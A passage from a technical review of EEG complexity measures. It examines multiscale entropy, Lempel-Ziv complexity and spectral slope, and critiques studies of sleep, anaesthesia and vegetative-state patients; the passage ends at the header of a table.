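Coarse-graining shortens the record and lowers its sampling rate. Thirty seconds recorded at 250 Hz contain 7,500 samples, which are reduced to 375 averages at scale 20. These averages are 80 milliseconds apart, or 12.5 per second, so they can't represent any frequency above 6.25 Hz. If the recording were made at 1,000 Hz, the averages at scale 20 would be only 20 milliseconds apart and could represent frequencies up to 25 Hz. Scale numbers therefore mean little without the sampling rate.

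Averaging is also a poor low-pass filter. At scale 20 in this example, a 10 Hz alpha rhythm keeps about 23% of its amplitude and reappears as a false 2.5 Hz rhythm.

Short epochs make coarse scales unreliable. *Multimodal Brain Signal Complexity Predicts Human Intelligence* (Thiele, Richter and Hilger, 2023) used scales 1 to 20 on 250 Hz recordings from 144 men, cut into two-second epochs. At scale 20, each epoch has only 25 points. With a tolerance of 0.2 SD at that scale, white noise would give about three matches per epoch, and fewer than one would be expected to still match when extended by a point, so the entropy would often be undefined. Adding up matches across epochs before taking the logarithm avoids this. The study's individual correlations with intelligence were small, about 0.2, and varied with scale and location. Differences between scales are hard to interpret when the precision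 of the estimates also changes with scale.

### Fixed and rescaled tolerances

In the original multiscale entropy method, the tolerance r is a fraction of the SD of the unsmoothed signal and stays the same at every scale. Averaging removes fast fluctuations and lowers the SD, so r becomes larger relative to the remaining signal, more stretches match, and entropy falls.

White noise is the clearest case. Averages of τ independent samples are still white noise, but their SD is smaller by a factor of √τ. At scale 20, a tolerance of 0.15 original SDs equals 0.67 SDs of the coarse-grained signal, and sample entropy falls from 2.47 at scale 1 to 1.01. If the analyst recomputes the tolerance at each scale, sample entropy stays at 2.47.

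Costa and colleagues defend the fixed tolerance, arguing that the way variance changes with averaging is part of the signal's temporal structure and that a complexity measure should reflect it. White noise has no structure at longer scales, so its curve should fall, while the curve for 1/f noise stays nearly flat at about 1.8. With a rescaled tolerance, both curves are flat, so their shapes no longer distinguish the two signals.

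This is a coherent definition of complexity, but it makes a coarse-scale value hard to interpret as a property of slow activity. Suppose two people have identical slow activity that resembles white noise at a coarse scale. One has no fast activity, and the other has fast activity with the same variance as the slow activity. After coarse-graining removes the fast activity, their signals are the same, but with a fixed tolerance of 0.15 their entropies are 2.47 and 2.13.

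The dispute was under way by 2004, when Nikulin and Brismar took part in a debate about whether multiscale entropy can separate healthy people from heart patients. *Multiscale entropy analysis of biological signals*, a later paper on scaling laws with the same main title as the 2005 article, tried to resolve that debate. PhysioNet's *Considerations regarding the selection of the parameter r for the calculation of sample entropy* describes the fixed tolerance as the usual choice. Kosciessa, Kloosterman and Garrett (2020), in *Standard multiscale entropy reflects neural dynamics at mismatched temporal scales*, found that over 90% of neuroscience applications used it, although researchers had proposed the rescaled version some fifteen years earlier.

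Kosciessa and colleagues tested the consequences on resting EEG from 47 younger and 52 older adults. The original method reproduced the known result that older adults have higher entropy at fine scales and lower entropy at coarse scales. Earlier studies had interpreted this as a shift from global to local processing. The team then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Change to the method | Problem it addresses | Result |
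|---|---|---|
| Tolerance recomputed at each scale | Coarse scales depend on the fast power that averaging removed | Coarse-scale age effect fell from r = 0.58 to 0.07; fine-scale effect stayed at about 0.45 |
| Butterworth low-pass filter instead of averaging | Fast rhythms leak into coarse scales | Cleaner removal of a simulated 10 Hz rhythm, otherwise similar |
| High-pass filter | Fine scales also contain slow activity | Fine-scale age effect fell to r = 0.09 |
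| Band-pass filter | Each scale mixes many frequencies | Older adults had higher entropy in the alpha band and lower in the beta band |

The coarse-scale effect thus came from fast activity. Older adults had more high-frequency power, so smoothing removed more of their variance and left the fixed tolerance too wide for the remaining signal. The fine-scale effect depended on slow activity, because scale 1 is the whole signal and slow waves account for most of its variance. The fine-scale effect also tracked the aperiodic slope. Fine-scale entropy no longer predicted age group once the team controlled for the slope, whereas the slope still predicted age group after they controlled for entropy. These results were nearly the opposite of the usual reading, in which fine scales reflect fast activity and coarse scales reflect slow activity.

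Rescaling the tolerance is therefore necessary for claims about slow activity, but it doesn't separate entropy from the spectrum at fine scales. Band-pass filters make the frequencies explicit, but they also make the signal more rhythmic and remove interactions between bands. Kosciessa and colleagues also used refined composite multiscale entropy to deal with the shortage of matches. At scale 20, the first window can start in 20 places, and the original method uses only one. The refined version adds up the match counts A and B over all 20 before taking the logarithm. This makes estimates from short records more stable, but the 20 series overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 20 separate recordings.

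### A prediction study in vegetative-state patients

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features of Electroencephalography Associated with Improved Awareness in Persistent Vegetative State*, applied multiscale entropy to 19 patients, 7 of whom improved. Each patient had two recordings at least 20 days apart. The team filtered the recordings to 2–70 Hz, reduced the sampling rate to 256 Hz and computed entropy at 40 scales for each of 16 electrodes, with m = 2 and r = 0.15. A support vector machine classifier then reached 92.93% accuracy on test data.

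The records are long enough for this analysis. Their 96,000 samples leave 2,400 points at scale 40, enough for about 20,000 matches even in white noise. But 96,000 samples at 256 Hz last 375 seconds, whereas the paper describes 15-minute segments, which would contain 230,400 samples.

The coarsest scales contain little of the EEG. At scale 40, the upper frequency limit is 3.2 Hz, and the filter had already removed everything below 2 Hz, so the value describes a band 1.2 Hz wide, apart from faster rhythms that leak through the averaging. The paper doesn't state whether the team recomputed the tolerance at each scale. If they kept the same tolerance at every scale, as is usual, the coarse values also depend on power at frequencies up to 70 Hz, including muscle activity.

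The direct comparisons found little evidence of a difference. Whether the area under the entropy curve rose or fell between recordings was not significantly related to improvement (p = 0.251). When the team tested the electrodes separately, one of the 16 gave a significant result (p = 0.036), which would not survive a standard correction for 16 tests.

The classifier's accuracy looks much stronger, but the way the data were split probably inflated it. The published percentages fit 311 training items and 297 test items. The total of 608 equals 19 patients times 16 electrodes times two recordings, so each item was probably one electrode's signal from one recording. If the split was random, electrodes from the same recording almost certainly ended up in both sets. The algorithm could then succeed by recognising a patient's EEG, which wouldn't help with a new patient. Always answering "not improved"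 would have scored 81% on the test items.

The percentages also imply that 112 items were labelled as improved, half of them in the test set. Seven improved patients, each with 16 electrodes and two recordings, would give 224 items, so the label probably applied to only one recording per patient. If that was the later recording, the model detected an improvement that had already begun rather than predicting it.

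Lai and colleagues conclude that multiscale entropy outperforms spectral power from a gap of 27.67 percentage points between two support vector machines. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the figures were 84.51% for entropy and 84.21% for spectral power. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the spectral percentages are consistent with a dataset of only 95 items. A fair test would apply both measures to the same recordings, made before any improvement, and exclude all of each test patient's data from training.

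## Whether complexity adds anything to the power spectrum

Filters, slow waves and sampling rates change LZ, and they also change the power spectrum. If the spectrum already determines LZ, a paper that reports lower complexity alongside stronger slow waves describes one change twice. The argument for this has three premises:

- In a stationary Gaussian signal, the spectrum fixes both the entropy rate and the statistics of the thresholded string.
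- Short EEG epochs are close to stationary and Gaussian.
- Differences in LZ between states largely disappear when the spectra match.

The statement about Gaussian signals follows from mathematics, but the statements about EEG depend on the recordings and could hold for some brain states but not others.

### What the spectrum determines in a Gaussian signal

A signal is Gaussian if any set of its samples follows a joint normal distribution. The means of the samples and the covariances between them fully determine this distribution. In a stationary signal, the mean is constant and the covariance between two samples depends only on the delay between them. The power spectrum contains the same information as the covariances at all delays. Two stationary Gaussian signals with the same mean and spectrum are therefore statistically identical, and no measure can tell them apart except by chance.

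For the signal before thresholding, the Kolmogorov-Szegő formula gives the entropy rate. Magland (2026), in *Computing the entropy rate of a quantized stationary Gaussian process*, writes it as

h = ½ log₂(2πe) + (1/4π) ∫ log₂ S(ω) dω

with the integral running from −π to π. S(ω) is the power at frequency ω in radians per sample, so π corresponds to the Nyquist limit. The formula averages the logarithm of the power, and every hertz below the Nyquist limit has equal weight.

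A related formula gives the variance that remains when someone predicts each sample from all earlier ones:

σₑ² = exp((1/2π) ∫ ln S(ω) dω)

The unpredictable part of the signal's variance is the geometric mean of the spectrum, and the total variance is the arithmetic mean. The two are equal for white noise, which has a flat spectrum and can't be predicted from its past. A steep spectrum has a geometric mean far below its arithmetic mean, so most of the variance is predictable. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring samples, only 19% of the variance is unpredictable.

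These formulas apply to the continuous signal and don't give the entropy rate of a binary string. For example, take noise filtered to have equal power up to 45 Hz and none above it, sampled at 450 Hz. The formula gives an entropy rate of minus infinity, because it takes the logarithm of zero power. But every fifth symbol of the thresholded string is an independent coin toss, so the string's entropy rate is at least 0.20 bits per symbol. The probability of a switch between neighbouring symbols gives an upper limit of 0.51 bits per symbol.

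Magland solves this problem for signals that a device rounds to steps of size Δ. Rounding acts roughly like adding noise with power Δ²/12 at every frequency, so replacing S(ω) with S(ω) + Δ²/12 keeps the logarithm finite. For steps up to the signal's standard deviation, the corrected formula agreed with simulations to within a few thousandths of a bit in most cases. The formula breaks down for much coarser steps, and splitting the signal at a single threshold is even coarser.

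The spectrum directly gives some statistics of the thresholded string. The arcsine rule used earlier for neighbouring samples applies at every delay, as *Covariance Recovery for One-Bit Sampled Data With Time-Varying Sampling Thresholds* (2022) sets out. Rice's formula, which *A Class of Random Binary Waveforms With Impulse-Like Autocorrelation* (2020) uses for thresholded noise, gives the average number of zero crossings per second as twice the root-mean-square frequency in hertz. That frequency is the square root of the power-weighted average of squared frequency. If Gaussian noise around 1 Hz has 100 times the power of noise around 20 Hz, the signal crosses zero about 4.4 times a second, compared with twice for the slow part alone.

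The probabilities of longer patterns also follow from the spectrum, but they generally have no simple formula. Researchers can estimate them by generating signals with that spectrum, thresholding the signals and counting the patterns.

### How close EEG comes to the Gaussian case

For non-Gaussian signals, *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) adds a term called the negentropy rate, which measures how far the signal is from Gaussian. This term lowers the entropy rate of the continuous signal, so the spectrum alone gives an upper limit on that rate.

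This limit doesn't apply to LZ. In a series of coin tosses scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, adding 0.9 times the previous toss to each toss never changes its sign, so thresholding the sums at zero gives a perfectly random string with 1 bit per symbol. A Gaussian signal with the same spectrum has a correlation of 0.50 between neighbouring samples, and its thresholded string has at most 0.92 bits per symbol. A signal's LZ can therefore be higher or lower than the value predicted from its spectrum.

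The usual reason for treating neural recordings as Gaussian is that they add up the activity of many cells. Magland assumes that the background noise recorded by electrodes inside the brain is Gaussian over windows short enough for the spectrum to stay roughly constant. Sums of many contributions tend towards a normal distribution if the contributions are nearly independent. In deep sleep they are not, because cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together, in periods called DOWN states. González, Cavelli and colleagues, in *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus*, attribute the drop in complexity during slow-wave sleep to these silences. The Gaussian assumption is therefore weak in one of the states that researchers most want to compare with waking. Burst suppression under deep anaesthesia is an even clearer exception.

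Shorter epochs help with stationarity, but they don't make individual waves Gaussian. A slow wave with a steep front and a shallow tail has the same shape in a two-second epoch as in a ten-second one.

### Phase-randomised surrogates

Researchers can test the Gaussian assumption by comparing a recording with artificial signals that share its spectrum:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of an epoch, which represents it as a sum of sine waves. Each wave has an amplitude and a phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts.
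2. Keep the amplitudes and replace the phases with random angles.
3. Add the waves together to obtain a new signal.
4. Threshold this signal with the original rule and count its patterns.
5. Repeat with other random phases and average the counts.

Computing LZ on phase-randomised copies of a signal estimates the LZ that a stationary Gaussian signal with the same spectrum would have. Randomising the phases keeps the spectrum but removes everything that depends on how the signal's component sine waves line up. For instance, a burst occurs where many waves briefly reinforce one another, and random phases spread its energy over the whole epoch. Shuffling the binary string also destroys the effect of the spectrum.

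The Fourier transform treats the epoch as a loop, so a jump between its last and first samples adds power at frequencies that the brain signal may not contain. For joint LZ, every channel needs the same random phase shift at a given frequency. Independent shifts would also destroy the correlations between channels, so a difference from the surrogates could reflect those correlations instead of anything beyond the spectrum.

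If real epochs from one state consistently score higher or lower than their surrogates, something other than the spectrum affects LZ in that state. This test is valid for a single state, but many studies use surrogates to compare two states. *Glutamatergic Neurons in the Preoptic Hypothalamus Promote Wakefulness*, a study of sleep, generated surrogates to look for changes in complexity beyond spectral ones. In the propofol study, Schartner and colleagues divided LZ by its value for phase-randomised data, and the result didn't change. They took this as evidence that LZ captures more than spectral changes.

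Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposing spectral and phasic differences in non-linear features between datasets*, show why such evidence can mislead. Suppose that waking and sleep have different spectra but exactly the same phases, and that LZ is 0.50 in waking and 0.40 in sleep. Randomising the phases might raise these values to 0.70 and 0.50. Subtracting these surrogate values from the originals gives −0.20 for waking and −0.10 for sleep, and dividing the originals by them gives 0.71 and 0.80. Either way, the corrected values differ even though the two states differ only in their spectra.

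The correction fails because the effect of a spectrum on LZ depends on the phases that accompany it. Randomizing the phases shows how much two spectra would change LZ in Gaussian signals, but the difference may not be the same with the phases of real brain activity. Mediano and colleagues simulated pairs of signals with identical phases and different spectra, varying the phases from constant to fully random. When the phases weren't fully random, the usual test often falsely detected a difference in LZ beyond the one caused by the spectra.

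The propofol result may still be correct, but dividing by surrogates can't establish it. The same caution applies to the phase-randomised comparisons in the rat study *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*.

### Splitting a difference into spectrum, phase and interaction

Mediano and colleagues avoid the problem by using phases from real recordings. They combine the amplitudes of one window with the phases of another, invert the Fourier transform and compute LZ for the resulting signal. Let L(T, R) be the average LZ for amplitudes from task windows and phases from randomly chosen rest windows, with L(T, T), L(R, T) and L(R, R) defined in the same way. The difference in LZ between task and rest then has three parts:

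spectrum = ½[L(T, T) − L(R, T)] + ½[L(T, R) − L(R, R)]

phase = ½[L(T, T) − L(T, R)] + ½[L(R, T) − L(R, R)]

interaction = [LZ(T) − L(T, T)] − [LZ(R) − L(R, R)]

The spectral part is the effect of swapping the amplitudes while keeping the source of the phases fixed, averaged over both phase sources. The phase part is the effect of swapping the phases while keeping the source of the amplitudes fixed, averaged in the same way. The interaction part compares the real windows with windows whose amplitudes and phases come from the same state but different moments, so it reflects any link between amplitudes and phases. The three parts add up exactly to the observed difference, and they don't depend on whether the analyst considers spectrum or phase first.

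In the sleep example, swapping phases between the states changes nothing because the phases are identical. The method therefore correctly assigns the whole difference of 0.10 to the spectrum.

Mediano and colleagues applied the method to MEG from 131 people who either rested or performed a task that required responding to some signals and holding back on others. Each person contributed 100 windows per condition, each 1,024 samples long (about four seconds). The team thresholded each of the 204 channels at its mean, counted patterns with LZ76 and repeated the phase swaps 500 times.

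LZ was lower over frontal regions during the task and higher elsewhere. The spectral part accounted for about 7.5 of the 8 units of difference, or 94%. The phase and interaction components contributed increases over frontal regions and decreases elsewhere. Both differed significantly from zero at most sensors, which shows that the signals weren't exactly stationary and Gaussian, though with 131 people even a tiny effect can be significant.

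A share of 7.5 out of 8 can only be a rough figure for the map as a whole, because if the other parts opposed the total difference at a sensor, the spectral part there would have to be larger than the total. The published maps also show the phase and interaction contributions separately for task and rest, but only the difference between the two conditions enters the sum.

This is the strongest support among these studies for the claim that differences in LZ disappear when spectra match. But everyone was awake in both conditions, so the comparison wasn't between levels of consciousness. Sleep and anaesthesia change the spectrum much more, but their slow waves and bursts also add phase structure, so the share of the LZ difference explained by the spectrum could be larger or smaller. Thresholding the Hilbert amplitude instead of the voltage might also change that share, because the amplitude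 follows bursts more directly.

### Correlation between neighbouring samples

Montoya and colleagues suggest that one value of the autocorrelation function, the correlation between neighbouring samples (lag 1), may contain most of the information in LZ. In their Markov chains, this value determines the entropy rate by construction. They also tested random Cantor sets, strings with long-range correlations that they made by repeatedly dividing an interval and deleting pieces at random. LZ again fell as the autocorrelation rose, though not linearly.

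They then analysed EEG from 51 people who saw pictures of happy faces, with 32 trials each. The relationship between LZ and lag-1 autocorrelation was nearly linear in both the 100 milliseconds before the picture and the last 200 milliseconds of the trial. They also analysed resting EEG from 53 channels in one person, recorded for five minutes with eyes open and five minutes with eyes closed. LZ was lower and autocorrelation higher when the eyes were closed.

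Before computing either measure, the team filtered the EEG to the alpha band, 8 to 13 Hz, which makes a close relation between the measures much more likely. A signal with only those frequencies is a fairly regular rhythm, and both measures then depend largely on how often the wave crosses the threshold. For long recordings, the signal's lag-1 autocorrelation is the average of cos(2πf/fₛ) over all frequencies f, weighted by power, where fₛ is the sampling rate. At the 512 Hz of the resting data, it must lie between 0.987 and 0.995, whatever the brain is doing. The filter also removed the slow waves and fast activity that change most in sleep and anaesthesia, and neither dataset included those states.

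With a wider range of frequencies, lag-1 autocorrelation can't replace LZ. Sampled at 250 Hz, an 18 Hz sine wave has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.90, the same as the signal with exponentially decaying autocorrelation in the earlier example. After thresholding, the sine wave has an entropy rate of 0, while the other signal has between 0.45 and 0.59 bits per sample. Their autocorrelations differ at longer lags, so their full power spectra differ too.

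Montoya and colleagues accept that the two measures aren't mathematically equivalent. Their advice to check LZ against simple measures of correlation is sound, but their EEG data support only the conclusion that, within the alpha band, changes in LZ mostly follow changes in the regularity of the rhythm.

### Which frequencies drive the changes

A method called CSER, for complexity via state-space entropy rate, estimates an entropy rate without thresholding the signal. The paper that introduced it, *Spectrally and temporally resolved estimation of neural signal diversity*, fits a model in which a hidden state develops over time and produces the recorded voltages. The model predicts each sample from the earlier ones, and CSER is the entropy of the prediction errors:

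CSER = ½ log(2πe σₑ²)

The model is linear and assumes Gaussian noise, so CSER depends only on the model's spectrum. CSER and LZ both rose in 15 people given LSD, and both fell in nine people in dreamless non-REM sleep and in four monkeys under ketamine and medetomidine, a sedative. A purely spectral measure can therefore reproduce the direction of LZ's best-known effects. This doesn't show that the spectrum explains their full size, and a reviewer criticised the paper for not correlating the two measures directly.

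Linear models can also estimate the entropy rate more accurately in practice. In simulations, CSER came close to the true entropy rate within about 1,000 samples, much sooner than LZ. When Magland compressed Gaussian signals rounded to steps of a quarter of the standard deviation, linear prediction came within 2 to 4% of the entropy rate, while general-purpose compression programs stayed 12 to 89% above it.

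Because the Kolmogorov-Szegő formula is a sum over frequencies, CSER splits exactly into frequency bands. In all three comparisons, the largest contribution came from frequencies above 25 Hz, which the paper calls gamma. González, Mateos and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Low frequency oscillations drive EEG's complexity changes during wakefulness and sleep*. In recordings from the cortex of 12 rats, they found that frequencies up to 12 Hz were enough to reproduce the drop in complexity during non-REM sleep.

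Band width explains part of the disagreement. A second reviewer of CSER noted that its gamma band is 75 Hz wide and its delta band only 3 Hz, so gamma might not stand out after dividing by width. By the formula, at the 200 Hz sampling rate used for these comparisons, doubling the power throughout delta adds 0.015 bits per sample, and doubling it throughout gamma adds 0.375 bits, 25 times as much. Gamma can therefore dominate the total even if delta changes more per hertz.

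Normalisation has an even larger effect. CSER first scales every signal to a variance of 1, so stronger slow waves reduce the relative power of everything else. Suppose delta makes up 40% of the variance in waking and grows in sleep until the total variance is four times as large, while activity at all other frequencies stays the same in microvolts. The share of the variance from those other frequencies then falls from 60% to 15%.

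| Band | Width | Change in actual power | Change after scaling | Contribution to CSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 1 to 4 Hz | 3 Hz | × 8.5 | × 2.1 | +0.02 bits |
| Other frequencies below 25 Hz | 22 Hz | None | × 0.25 | −0.22 bits |
| Gamma, 25 to 100 Hz | 75 Hz | None | × 0.25 | −0.75 bits |

CSER falls by 0.95 bits, and the method assigns 79% of the drop to gamma, even though only delta changed. So gamma can account for most of the change in CSER even when slow waves cause that change. The published split between bands therefore can't establish whether gamma activity changed in the real data, though this calculation doesn't show that it stayed constant. Reporting each band's contribution per hertz, alongside its unscaled power, would be much more informative.

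Muscle activity may also have contributed to the result of the sleep comparison, which used scalp EEG. It is less likely to explain the monkey result, because those electrodes lay on the cortex.

González and colleagues also used a different measure, permutation min-entropy, which depends only on how often the most common rank order occurs in runs of five samples. For the low band, they chose delays of 25 samples for waking, 21 for REM sleep and 17 for non-REM sleep, or about 24, 21 and 17 milliseconds at 1,024 Hz. Longer delays gave higher values in all three states, so the choice of delay widened the gap between waking and non-REM sleep. Comparing the states at one common delay would show how much of the gap comes from the signal.

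For the high band, González and colleagues used a delay of one sample. They estimate that such short runs mainly capture frequencies from about 200 to 512 Hz. The values followed muscle tone, with values in REM sleep close to those in non-REM sleep rather than waking. They acknowledge that they may have missed relevant information between 12 and 200 Hz, a range that includes the entire gamma band of the CSER study. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a role for gamma.

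Their evidence for slow activity is better. Waking and REM sleep also had higher values than non-REM sleep in low-frequency signals recorded inside the cortex of other rats, and in artificial signals the team built from the impulses of single neurons. Muscle activity can't easily explain this agreement.

The propofol study suggests that both ends of the spectrum contain useful information. Schartner and colleagues computed complexity separately for each frequency band. Complexity in the delta, beta and gamma bands distinguished waking from unconsciousness better than complexity in the theta and alpha bands.

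### Computability, redundancy and consciousness

The reduction argument can support three different claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

For stationary Gaussian signals, average LZ can be computed exactly from the full power spectrum, and the spectrum also accounted for nearly all of the difference in LZ between task and rest. Delta power, the aperiodic slope and lag-1 autocorrelation are only summaries of the spectrum, so a state may change LZ without changing a given one of them. A state may also change one of these summaries without changing LZ, because many different spectra give the same LZ.

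LZ is redundant as a marker if adding it to spectral measures does not improve the classification of new patients. It could improve classification even if the spectrum fully determined it, because a few dozen patients may be too few to find the right weights for a hundred frequencies, and LZ already combines them into one number. LZ could also contain information about phases and still be redundant, if slow-wave power already separates the groups.

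The evidence is mixed. In the propofol study, delta power as a share of total power distinguished waking from unconsciousness as well as the complexity measures did. The study had only seven volunteers and the two states differed greatly, so one marker had little room to outperform another. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness*, however, reports that entropy measures discriminated better than spectral ones.

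Both claims are compatible with LZ being informative about consciousness. If the spectrum changes when people lose consciousness, a number computed from the spectrum can track that loss. The DOWN states of deep sleep could produce both the slow waves and the lower complexity, in which case neither measure is more fundamental.

The reduction argument weakens the use of LZ as support for theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory and the entropic brain hypothesis both link consciousness to the complexity or entropy of brain activity, and researchers often cite lower LZ in sleep and anaesthesia as evidence for them. If stronger slow waves account for the whole drop, any theory that predicts slow waves during unconsciousness predicts the drop equally well. To favour theories based on complexity, researchers would need to find a difference in LZ that remains after a valid correction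 for the spectrum.

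## Complexity compared with spectral slope in sleep, anaesthesia and genetic disorders

A power spectrum has a value for every frequency, so researchers often summarise it by its aperiodic slope to compare it with a single number such as LZ. If power falls in proportion to 1/fˢ, the exponent s measures the steepness. The program FOOOF estimates s after fitting and removing rhythmic peaks, such as the alpha peak. Those peaks still affect LZ, so the two measures can differ even when the full spectrum determines both.

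### Sleep stages and waking tasks

Höhn, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States*, recorded 28 healthy men aged 18 to 25 on three days and the nights that followed. They computed spectral slope and Lempel-Ziv complexity (LZ) from 11 scalp electrodes in four-second epochs sampled at 250 Hz, over a wide range (1 to 45 Hz) and a narrow one (30 to 45 Hz). For LZ, they filtered the EEG to each range, thresholded the Hilbert amplitude at its median and counted patterns with LZW. For the slope, they used FOOOF in the wide range and a straight-line fit in the narrow one.

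Non-REM sleep has three stages, from light (N1) to deep (N3). The waking conditions were resting with eyes closed, resting with eyes open, pressing a button for one tone but not another, learning word pairs, and recalling them.

| Measure | From waking to N3 | REM sleep | From rest to tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, 1 to 45 Hz | Steeper | Partway back to waking | Flatter |
| LZ, 1 to 45 Hz | Lower | Partway back to waking | Higher |
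| Slope, 30 to 45 Hz | Steeper, with a small reversal in N3 | Steepest of all stages | Flatter |
| LZ, 30 to 45 Hz | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Lower |

In the wide range, the two measures followed almost the same course. A classifier that used the values from all electrodes identified sleep stages more accurately from the slope, but distinguished the five waking conditions more accurately from LZ. LZ differed between rest with closed and open eyes, and the slope did not. Höhn and colleagues attribute LZ's advantage among the waking conditions to the alpha rhythm, which is stronger with closed eyes. LZ therefore contained information that the slope lacked, but alpha power would probably have supplied it too.

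In the narrow range, the measures moved in different directions. The team takes this as clear evidence that they are not redundant, but the method makes such disagreement likely. In Gaussian noise, the Hilbert amplitude crosses its median at a rate proportional to the power-weighted standard deviation of frequency within the band. If the spectral exponent rises from 2 to 3, this standard deviation falls from 5.5 to 1.9 Hz in the 1–45 Hz band, but only from 4.3 to 4.2 Hz in the 30–45 Hz band.

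Even a large change in slope would therefore leave narrow-band LZ almost unchanged. That it stays flat across sleep stages reflects the filter more than the brain, and Höhn and colleagues sensibly advise caution with LZ in such a narrow frequency range.

The narrow-band slope separated REM sleep from waking better than the other measures. It was also the only measure that reliably predicted performance on the button task. People with flatter slopes responded faster and more accurately, a correlation that was significant in three of four sessions. The slope's correlation with word recall was significant at only a few electrodes.

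Muscle activity could explain part of these results, because it flattens the slope by adding power at high frequencies and is weakest in REM sleep, where the slope was steepest. The differences between sleep stages remained after the team statistically removed the effect of the chin-muscle signal's slope. Muscle activity is harder to rule out for the waking tasks, because the chin-muscle slope followed the order of the tasks slightly more closely than the EEG slope did, and the recall task required people to speak. A chin electrode also can't measure all the muscles that affect the scalp recordings.

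### Dreaming in sleep and under propofol

Differences between sleep stages are weak evidence about experience, because much else changes too. A stricter test compares people in the same stage who were and were not dreaming. Aamodt and colleagues let 27 partially sleep-deprived volunteers fall asleep in the evening, woke them repeatedly and asked what had last gone through their minds. The team computed LZ and the slope from 62 electrodes in eight-second windows, using frequencies up to 40 Hz.

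LZ averaged 0.541 in waking, 0.544 in N1, 0.496 in N2, 0.451 in N3 and 0.532 in REM sleep. The slope gave broadly similar results and correlated with LZ. The main difference was that the slope differed significantly between waking and N1, whereas LZ did not after correction for multiple tests.

The team compared dreaming with non-dreaming using 99 awakenings from N2. LZ over the back of the head averaged 0.467 before the 73 reports with dream content and 0.461 before the 10 reports of no experience. In the other 16 awakenings, people felt they had been dreaming but could recall nothing. Neither LZ nor the slope differed significantly between these groups. LZ also didn't rise with ratings of how diverse, vivid or perceptual the dreams were, although a smaller study by the same team had found a link with perceptual dreams.

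There were only ten reports of no experience, so a modest difference in LZ could have been missed. The published figures are compatible with LZ being up to about 0.025 higher during dreaming, which is more than half the drop from N2 to N3. But they make it unlikely that dreaming raises LZ by as much as the difference between N2 and waking.

*A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* (Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach under propofol, but compared LZ with a version of PCI rather than with the slope. Twenty volunteers received enough propofol that only loud calling and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle could rouse them. Across 52 awakenings, they reported an experience 24 times and no experience 5 times, and gave no usable answer the other 23 times.

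LZ fell from 0.309 in waking with closed eyes to 0.274 under sedation. During sedation it averaged 0.278 before reports of experience and 0.270 before reports of no experience, a difference that was not significant. PCI values didn't distinguish the reports either, but the team measured them over several minutes that ended a minute before each awakening, so the measurements may have missed the relevant moment.

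Five reports of no experience are too few to show that LZ is unrelated to dreaming. But LZ was well below its waking level even before people woke and described an experience, so a low value can't show that a sedated person is experiencing nothing. This conclusion assumes that the reports describe the minutes before waking, not the moment of waking itself.

The two studies' absolute LZ values aren't comparable, although both studies came from Oslo and used the same threshold and type of divisor. Waking LZ was about 0.54 in the sleep study, at 250 Hz, and 0.31 to 0.33 in the propofol study, at 1,000 Hz.

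### Propofol in simulations, monkeys and rats

Medel, Irani and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity and 1/f slope jointly reflect brain states*, tested how closely LZ complexity and spectral slope are linked. They first generated 256 five-second artificial signals, sampled at 1,000 Hz, with random phases and spectral exponents from 0 to 2. LZ complexity fell steadily as the exponent rose, and a smooth curve fit the relation with an R² above 0.99.

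The fall occurs because signals of this kind cross the threshold less often as the exponent rises, from about 220 times per second at an exponent of 1 to about 30 at an exponent of 2. The close fit is expected in theory, because these signals are approximately Gaussian and their spectra differed only in the exponent.

The slope no longer determined LZ when the team varied other properties. Real spectra often flatten below a certain frequency, called the knee. Moving the knee to a higher frequency raised LZ at the same slope, and removing high frequencies lowered LZ.

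The team also simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and varied the strength of inhibition from a quarter to four times its normal value. Stronger inhibition made the slope steeper and lowered LZ, and the rank correlation between the two measures had an absolute value of 0.96. This suggests that both measures may change under propofol for the same reason, since the drug strengthens inhibition in the brain.

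The team then analysed existing recordings from two macaques, each with 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain, and two rats, each with 16 electrodes. Propofol steepened the slope and lowered LZ in both species. In the monkeys, the change of state accounted for 47% of the variance in slope but only 6% of the variance in LZ.

Spectral slope and LZ were much less closely related in these recordings than in the simulations. Across the 288 electrodes, the change in slope explained only 20% of the variance in the change in LZ. A model that treated each animal separately explained 23%, and one rat showed no significant relation. Medel and colleagues describe a "one-to-one mapping" in both the artificial and the real data, but their results support this only for the artificial signals.

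The unexplained 80% doesn't measure how much independent information LZ contains, because both estimates include random error, which weakens any correlation between them. The slope was also fitted between 30 and 80 Hz, whereas LZ was computed from the whole signal, in which slow activity is much stronger. A slope fitted to the same frequencies as LZ might have correlated with it more strongly. Electrodes in one animal also record overlapping activity, so 288 electrodes from four animals provide far less evidence than 288 independent measurements would.

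### Wakefulness despite an anaesthetic

In ordinary anaesthesia, the drug is present when the animal is unconscious and absent when it is awake, so a marker might track the drug instead of the animal's state. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (Pal, Li and colleagues, 2020) separated the drug's presence from the animal's state in rats that continuously inhaled the anaesthetic sevoflurane.

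The team used a fine probe to deliver carbachol or noradrenaline into the cortex of anaesthetised rats. Carbachol imitates acetylcholine, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. When it reached the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, the rats righted themselves or tried to, and four regained full mobility while still breathing the anaesthetic. Carbachol in the parietal cortex, further back, had no such effect, and neither did noradrenaline at either site. But all four treatments replaced the large slow waves of anaesthesia with the fast, low-amplitude EEG typical of waking.

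The researchers computed LZ in ten-second windows from frequencies below 175 Hz and divided it by the value for phase-randomised signals. They measured connectivity as the similarity of fast activity (85 to 155 Hz) at different electrodes. The LZ values below come from the frontal electrode.

| Condition | Behaviour | Slow-wave power | LZ | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
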